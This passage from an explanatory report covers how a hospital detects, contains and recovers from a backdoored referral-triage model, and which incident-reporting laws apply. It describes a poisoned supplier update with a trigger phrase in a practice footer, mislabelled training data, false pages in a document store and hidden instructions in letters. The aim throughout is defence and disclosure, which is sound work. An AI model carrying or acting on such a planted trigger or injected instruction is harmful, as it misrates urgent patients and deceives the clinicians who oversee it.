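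Restoring a backup removes a manipulation only if the backup predates it. If the hospital keeps nightly backups for 30 days and the attack started 14 months ago, every backup contains the altered system. Checking the backups' hashes won't reveal the alteration, because the hospital recorded those hashes after the attack began. NIST tells organisations to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring them. The health guide's recovery steps don't mention this check, though the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025) describes plans for a separate recovery playbook that would cover secure, verifiable copies of models.

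NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, warns that a flaw in one model may also exist in previous models and that building a resistant replacement may be hard. Restoring an earlier version is unlikely to help against altered scans or hidden instructions, because these exploit how the models work.

Search software often stores each document as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. Deleting a false page from the document store may leave its embedding and a copy of its text in the search index, where the system can still find them. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends rebuilding the embeddings after removing poisoned data.

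### Why retraining may leave a backdoor

Goh and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning, training on human feedback and adversarial training. The simple scoring model from the section on poisoning shows how this can happen. For each training letter, the software adjusts a phrase's weight by

**change in weight = learning rate × (correct answer − predicted probability) × phrase present (1 or 0)**

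Clean new training letters don't contain the trigger phrase, so the last term is always zero and the phrase keeps its weight of −4 however long training continues. In a large network, though, the same weights help to process many phrases, so training on clean text can slowly weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found.

Retraining works better once investigators know the trigger, because they can add correctly labeled urgent letters that contain the phrase. The model gives such a letter a 12% chance of being urgent when the correct answer is 100%, so training on each one raises the weight. This repairs only the trigger they found, and an attacker who planted one may have planted others. It is safer to discard the model, return to a base model from a trusted source and fine-tune it again on data that people have checked.

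### Testing before the restart

The health guide requires the hospital to retest the model on its original benchmarks and on cases that represent the period of the incident. These tests are necessary but may miss a backdoor. Goh and colleagues suggest harder tests of clinical reasoning, arguing that a poisoned model's faulty logic is more likely to show there. They give no test results to support this, and a model that reasons well except when its trigger is present would presumably pass.

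The hospital should therefore try to repeat the attack, as the Coalition also recommends. If the manipulation affected 40 known letters, all 40 should now get the right rating. But 40 successes give 95% confidence that fewer than 7.2% of such letters would still fail. With 300 varied letters that contain the trigger and no failures, that limit falls to 1%. The hospital should also repeat the tests that change one detail at a time, on the complete system and with its new credentials, because a restored model can still go wrong if the old threshold or search index is still in place.

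### From alarm to restart

Suppose the supplier delivers version 3.3 of the referral model. It passes the hospital's acceptance tests and goes live at 09:00 on a Wednesday. It contains a backdoor triggered by a phrase in one large practice's standard footer.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The chart for the practice raises an alarm. It shows 8 urgent ratings in five days, when 48 would be normal. The security lead stops the deletion of logs and has staff copy the weights, prompt, settings, search index and logs. |
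| 09:15 | The number of letters is normal and the practice hasn't changed its template. Every hash matches the approved list. |
| 09:30 | The security lead and the clinical safety lead send the practice's new referrals to clinicians for manual rating. |
| 10:30 | Staff replay the 62 letters from the practice that the system rated routine against the doctor's request. Version 3.3 rates all 62 routine again, but version 3.2 rates 40 of them urgent. |
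| 12:00 | Staff change one detail at a time. Deleting the footer phrase makes version 3.3 rate the 40 letters urgent. Adding it to urgent letters from other practices makes them routine. |
| 12:30 | The hospital takes version 3.3 out of use, revokes its credentials and keeps a copy on an isolated computer. Clinicians rate all new referrals, reading the urgent requests first. |
| 14:00 | Two other hospitals test invented letters that contain the phrase and get the same result from version 3.3. |
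| 16:00 | The stored copy of version 3.2 matches its original hash, passes the reference test set and rates 300 urgent letters containing the phrase correctly. It starts in read-only mode with new credentials. |
| Tuesday 16:00 | After 400 letters, version 3.2 agrees with the clinicians as often as it did before the update. |
| 17:00 | Both leads approve the restart. Clinicians keep rating the affected practice's letters for another week. |

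Full manual rating lasted 28.5 hours and covered about 475 letters, which took nearly 24 hours of clinician time. The hospital could have avoided most of that work by keeping version 3.3 and sending clinicians only the letters with the footer phrase. But a model with one planted trigger may have more, and nobody had checked for others.

By Monday afternoon the hospital knows that the fault came with the supplier's update, but it can't tell whether anyone planted it. Models sometimes learn a false connection by accident, for instance if a practice's past referrals were nearly all routine. On Wednesday the supplier finds 100 training letters, all from one contractor's account, that describe urgent symptoms, contain the phrase and carry the label "routine". That makes an accident very unlikely, though someone may have stolen the contractor's password. The hospital had contained the problem two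 days earlier, and waiting for this evidence would have put another 16 urgent patients in the wrong queue.

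## Tracing affected decisions and reporting the incident

Patients whose referrals the system rated wrongly are still in the wrong queue after it returns to service. The hospital has to find them, correct their ratings and tell them what happened, and it may have to tell regulators too. In the running example, nobody noticed the manipulation for 180 days. In that time the system rated 72,000 referrals and wrongly marked 1,440 of them as routine.

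### Fixing the exposure window

The search should start from the last date the hospital knows the system was sound, which may be well before the first sign of trouble. Suppose the system last passed the reference test set on 2 March and the earliest suspicious rating dates from 9 March. Starting from 2 March adds 2,800 referrals to the search, but it avoids missing any patient affected in the week between.

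The period under review can safely start at the date of a passed test only if that test could have detected this particular manipulation. If a backdoor came with an update, the period starts when the update went live.

The window ends at containment, but a wrong rating can still cause harm later. Another department may have copied it into a summary, or the supplier may have used it as a label in new training data. Staff should search for these copies and correct them.

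### Listing the decisions and narrowing the list

The hospital can build the list from its decision records and check it against the booking system. The list should include patients who have since died or moved away, because they or their families may be owed an explanation. It should also include ratings that a clinician confirmed, because the clinician may have spent only eight seconds reviewing them.

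Re-deciding all 72,000 referrals at three minutes each would take 3,600 hours. If clinicians can spare a total of eight hours a day, that is 450 days, two and a half times as long as the attack lasted. The hospital therefore has to narrow the list, and how far it can do so depends on the route the manipulation took.

| Route | Decisions to recheck | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold | Scores between the old and new cut-offs | Score and threshold for each case |
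| Edited system prompt | Everything rated under that version | Prompt version |
| False page in the document store | Cases in which the model retrieved the page | Retrieved documents |
| Hidden instruction in letters | Letters that contain the hidden text | Original files |
| Backdoor with a known trigger | Inputs that contain the trigger | Input text and model version |
| Poisoned data with no known trigger | Everything that version rated | Model version |

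Suppose the records show that the manipulation affected only one large practice, which sends a fifth of the referrals. Clinicians would then have 14,400 decisions to review, which would take 720 hours, or 90 days. This is still too slow for someone with a suspected cancer, but clinicians can use the family doctors' own requests to put the most likely cases first. Over the 180 days, the practice's doctors asked for an urgent appointment 2,520 times, and the system overruled them 2,232 times. Clinicians can read the letters for those 2,232 cases in 112 hours, or 14 days. In the example, all 1,440 altered ratings are among them. In a real hospital, some doctors would have forgotten to mark the request as urgent, so clinicians would still have to read the other letters afterwards.

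Replaying the letters on an older, untouched version of the model also helps to sort them. If that version rates each altered letter urgent 90% of the time, a single run misses about 144 of the 1,440, and three runs together miss one or two. But the hospital shouldn't use a replay to conclude that anyone was unaffected, because the older version also makes mistakes and, if it came from the same supplier, may contain a flaw that nobody has found.

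### When the records can't narrow the list

A hospital that kept only the final ratings can't tell which letters contained a trigger or which guidance the model used, so it has to treat all 72,000 decisions as suspect. It should review them in order of likely harm, while asking every referring doctor to name patients whose wait seems too long.

A random sample can show how widespread the problem is, but it can't show that a patient outside the sample was unaffected. Suppose investigators suspect the one practice but can't prove it, so they check 500 ratings from the others and find none altered. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the other practices' ratings were altered. However, 0.6% of 57,600 decisions is still about 340 patients. The hospital can therefore review the other practices last, but it can't leave them out.

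Investigators should run the same check even when the logs point to one practice, because whoever altered the system may also have altered the logs.

### Re-deciding in order of urgency

Patients who are still waiting come first, because a new rating can still help them. If a routine appointment takes 11 weeks and an urgent one takes two, about 616 of the 1,440 patients will still be waiting when the hospital contains the attack. The hospital can still see 112 of those about as soon as the right rating would have allowed. To find all 616, clinicians need to read the 955 overruled requests from the past 11 weeks, which takes six days. They should start with letters that mention the most dangerous symptoms.

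The other 824 patients have already had their appointments, so new ratings would not help them. A clinician needs to read their test results and later notes to check whether the delay caused harm. At 20 minutes a patient, this takes 275 hours, much longer than re-rating their letters.

Reviewers should not see the original rating, for the same reason as in routine monitoring. The software should store the new decision beside the old one, because overwriting the old rating would destroy evidence.

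### What mass reviews achieve

Michigan's unemployment agency carried out a similar review, but the cause was a faulty design, not an attack, so the case is only an analogy. Between 2013 and 2015, the agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud automatically. It reviewed 22,427 of these fully automated findings and overturned 93% of them. It also reviewed 31,206 cases in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong too. The state refunded about $21 million.

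The review corrected many decisions, but by the time it finished in 2017, some claimants had lost wages and tax refunds, and some had filed for bankruptcy. Wrong decisions would be harder to remedy in health care, because a refund cannot undo a late diagnosis.

Michigan's reviewers found a wrong decision in almost every automated file they opened. At the hypothetical hospital, only one decision in 50 was altered, so unless the hospital first narrowed down which letters to review, clinicians would probably become less attentive after the first few hundred.

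### Telling the people affected

The best way to notify patients who are still waiting is to call them with a new appointment. After a clinician has checked for harm, patients who have already been seen should get a letter explaining what went wrong, what the check found and whom to call. Staff should write these letters without using the system that caused the problem.

Writing immediately to everyone in the exposure window would worry 49 unaffected people for each affected one. But if the records can't narrow the list, confirming who was affected could take more than a year. In that case, the hospital should publish a general notice with a phone number and a list of symptoms that justify a call.

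### Which reporting rules apply

Lawmakers wrote most incident-reporting rules with stolen data, stopped services or injured people in mind. These rules are hard to apply to the backdoored update from the previous section, because the attacker never entered the hospital's network, copied no data and caused no outage. For each rule, the table assumes the same attack on an organisation that the rule covers.

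| Rule | Who tells whom | Time limit | Does the backdoored update qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal incident rules | Agency to CISA | 1 hour | Yes |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Hospital to patients and the federal health department | 60 days | Probably not |
| US device rules, for manufacturers | Manufacturer to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Yes, if the software is a medical device and a repeat could cause serious injury |
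| US device rules, for hospitals | Hospital to manufacturer, and to the FDA after a death | 10 working days | Only after a death or serious injury |
| US critical infrastructure rule | Covered operator to CISA | 72 hours | Unclear, and not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Provider to national authority | 15 days, or 10 after a death | Only after serious harm, and probably not before December 2027 |
| EU and British device rules | Manufacturer to regulator | 15 days, or 10 after a death | Yes, if the software is a medical device and could have caused serious harm |
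| EU network security directive (NIS2) | Hospital to national authority | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report | Probably |
| EU and UK data protection law | Hospital to regulator, and to patients if the risk is high | 72 hours; patients without undue delay | Arguably |
| UK network security regulations | NHS trust to regulator | 72 hours | No |
| Duty of candour in England | Care provider to patient | As soon as reasonably practicable | Yes, if it could cause at least moderate harm |

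Nearly all these time limits start when someone becomes aware of the incident, so an operator that never looks for manipulation can go 14 months without missing a deadline. HIPAA is a partial exception because its 60 days start when the hospital would have discovered the breach with reasonable diligence.

### United States

Federal agencies have the clearest duty to report. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, an incident includes anything that jeopardises the integrity of information or a system without lawful authority, so tampering can be an incident even if no data is stolen and nothing stops working. A veterans' hospital that ran the backdoored version would have to report the incident to CISA within an hour of its security team identifying it. If the incident was likely to cause demonstrable harm to public health, the agency would also have to tell Congress within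 seven days.

CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the form covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. Mislabelled training letters from a contractor's account don't fit neatly into any of these categories, so an agency should describe in its own words how the letters affected the model.

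HIPAA requires hospitals to tell patients about a breach, which it defines as the impermissible acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information. That definition doesn't include changing information, and the attacker in the example saw no patient's records. HIPAA's definition of a security incident does include unauthorised modification and interference with a system, but the hospital only has to respond to the incident and document it. State breach laws mostly require someone to have acquired personal data, so they usually wouldn't apply either.

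The Health Sector Coordinating Council tells triage staff to check for duties under HIPAA, FDA rules, the critical infrastructure law and state law. But in describing the types of AI incident, its guide mentions notification duties only under privacy breaches. A team that has classed its incident as a model compromise could easily assume it has nobody to notify.

Medical device rules fit this problem better because they concern performance. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody has been hurt. Hospitals have no such duty, so a hospital that catches a backdoor before it harms anyone can choose whether to report it. The referral software might not be covered by these rules at all, because US law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from its definition of a medical device.

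The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would extend mandatory reporting to many private hospitals. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino reports that the rule was still pending on 10 November, so only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA. Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred.

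The 2024 proposal included a "substantial" loss of integrity among the incidents to report, but set no numerical threshold. Eight wrong ratings out of 400 could count as substantial because of their effect on patients, or as trivial because 98% of ratings were unaffected. Many of those who commented on the proposal wanted a narrower scope, so the final definition may be less likely to require a report. The rule could resolve the ambiguity by treating any deliberate change to a system that influences medical care as substantial.

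### European Union

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions, which fits the referral example well. In one of its cases, an AI system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition as a result. The provider doesn't have to show that anyone attacked the system.

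But the incident must have led to serious harm, such as a life-threatening illness or a longer hospital stay, and the causal link must be at least reasonably likely. That link is hard to establish when a patient's disease might have progressed anyway. If the hospital catches the manipulation before any patient suffers serious harm, Article 73 doesn't apply, unless the manipulation infringes fundamental rights on a large scale.

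The reporting duty in Article 73 formally applies already. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, but the postponement does not cover Article 73. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

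In practice it probably applies to very little, because the article that defines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the amendments were final, listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers planned to delay. The rule that requires a hospital or agency to alert its provider to a serious incident is also postponed, so the provider may not hear about such incidents until that rule takes effect.

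The Act exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, so a benefits agency could run an unchanged fraud model without this duty until then. A private hospital's unchanged system might never be subject to it.

Other European rules fill part of the gap now. If the referral software is a medical device, device law requires the manufacturer to report incidents that led to serious harm or might have done so. For such devices, Article 73 will add only a duty to report infringements of fundamental rights. Under NIS2, incidents include any event that compromises the integrity of data or services. A hospital must report an incident if it could cause considerable damage to other people, and misjudging urgent patients should meet that test.

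Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which matters if the backdoor was in the underlying model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will also receive serious-incident reports about systems it supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

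Article 73 could also delay a repair. Before telling the authorities, a provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the cause. The European Commission counts software updates, configuration changes and edits to logs as possible alterations. A provider should therefore send an incomplete first report, which the Act allows, and keep an exact copy of the faulty version before replacing anything.

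### United Kingdom

UK data protection law, like the EU's, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, among other things. The word "alteration" makes this definition broader than HIPAA's. A hospital should notify the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours, and the patients too if their health is at risk. A supplier could argue that the manipulated model created a new, inaccurate rating and didn't alter existing data, but the hospital shouldn't rely on that argument, because a wrong rating in a patient's record is the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent.

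The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require NHS trusts in England to report an incident only if it significantly affects the continuity of an essential service. The referral system kept running, so the backdoor wouldn't have to be reported under them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, widens the definition of a reportable incident to include events that could harm a system's operation or security, and requires a first notice within 24 hours. A trust should check which of the bill's provisions are in force.

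The duty of candour best fits a silent compromise because it applies whatever caused the incident. It requires care providers in England to tell a patient about an unintended or unexpected incident that could result in moderate harm or worse. The hospital can therefore notify its patients before it knows whether anyone attacked the system. The duty doesn't cover welfare benefits, so a department with a manipulated fraud model would mainly have to follow data protection law.

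### Supplier notice and information sharing

A supplier may learn of a compromise long before its customers do. HIPAA requires a supplier that handles patient data for a hospital to report security incidents, including unauthorised changes. However, it allows up to 60 days to report a breach and sets no specific deadline for other incidents, so the hospital needs to set one in the contract.

Several of the rules above set a limit of 72 hours, which is a reasonable maximum, but suppliers should aim to give notice sooner. If fifty hospitals run the same version and each gets eight altered ratings a day, waiting 72 hours allows another 1,200 altered ratings. A 24-hour limit would reduce that to 400. A supplier can send the first notice within a day because it needs only the version, its hash and a warning to stop using it.

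The event that starts the reporting period matters just as much. In the previous section's example, the supplier found the mislabelled training letters on Wednesday. If the contract had started the period at a "confirmed attack", the supplier would have had until Saturday to report it, five days after the hospital took the model out of use. The contract should start the period at reasonable suspicion and define an incident to include any unauthorised change in the model's behaviour, even if it causes no data loss or outage. It should also require the supplier to pass on warnings from the company whose model it rents, and to give customers the trigger and test cases they need to find affected decisions.

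Hospitals can also share what they know with the government. In January 2025, CISA released an AI playbook for members of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments. It explains how to share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily, what protections apply and what CISA does with the reports. Because sharing is voluntary, the hospital doesn't have to decide whether its incident meets a legal definition. It could send the footer phrase, the model's hash and a few invented letters on the Monday afternoon, without any patient data.

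Some of the legal protection for sharing threat data is less secure than it was. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share this data. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that infrastructure operators' associations have asked Congress to renew the law for another ten years. Mascellino notes that a separate programme can protect information submitted to CISA from public disclosure. The hospital's lawyer should check both protections before an incident, because there will be little time during one.

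### Whether to go public before there is a fix

Early disclosure is easier to justify for a silent compromise than for most software flaws. A silent compromise causes no outage, so other hospitals may not find the problem unless someone tells them. They can also protect patients without a fix, by returning to an earlier version or rating letters by hand. Patients who know about the problem can ask their doctor to follow up on an appointment, and publicity puts pressure on a slow supplier. Mindgard published its Doctronic findings 39 days after first reporting them to the company.

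However, publishing too much can make the harm worse. Anyone who knows the footer phrase can add it to a letter, and fraud rings could profit from a phrase that lowered fraud scores. An announcement also alerts the attacker, who may then delete evidence. Early figures are often wrong, too. In May 2018, after an administrative failure rather than an attack, the British government announced that an estimated 450,000 women in England had missed an invitation to breast screening. Officials later cut the estimate by more than half, but by then many women had worried unnecessarily.

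Most of these objections concern publishing the trigger or an unchecked number, and the hospital can withhold both. It should tell regulators, the supplier and other customers on the day it confirms the fault, and call affected patients as it finds them. Once it has copied the evidence, it should publicly name the product and version and explain how to switch to manual rating. It can publish the trigger when customers have removed that version, or after a fixed period such as 90 days, so that the supplier can't delay indefinitely. If criminals are already using the trigger, the hospital should publish it sooner, because secrecy then leaves people unaware that they are at risk.
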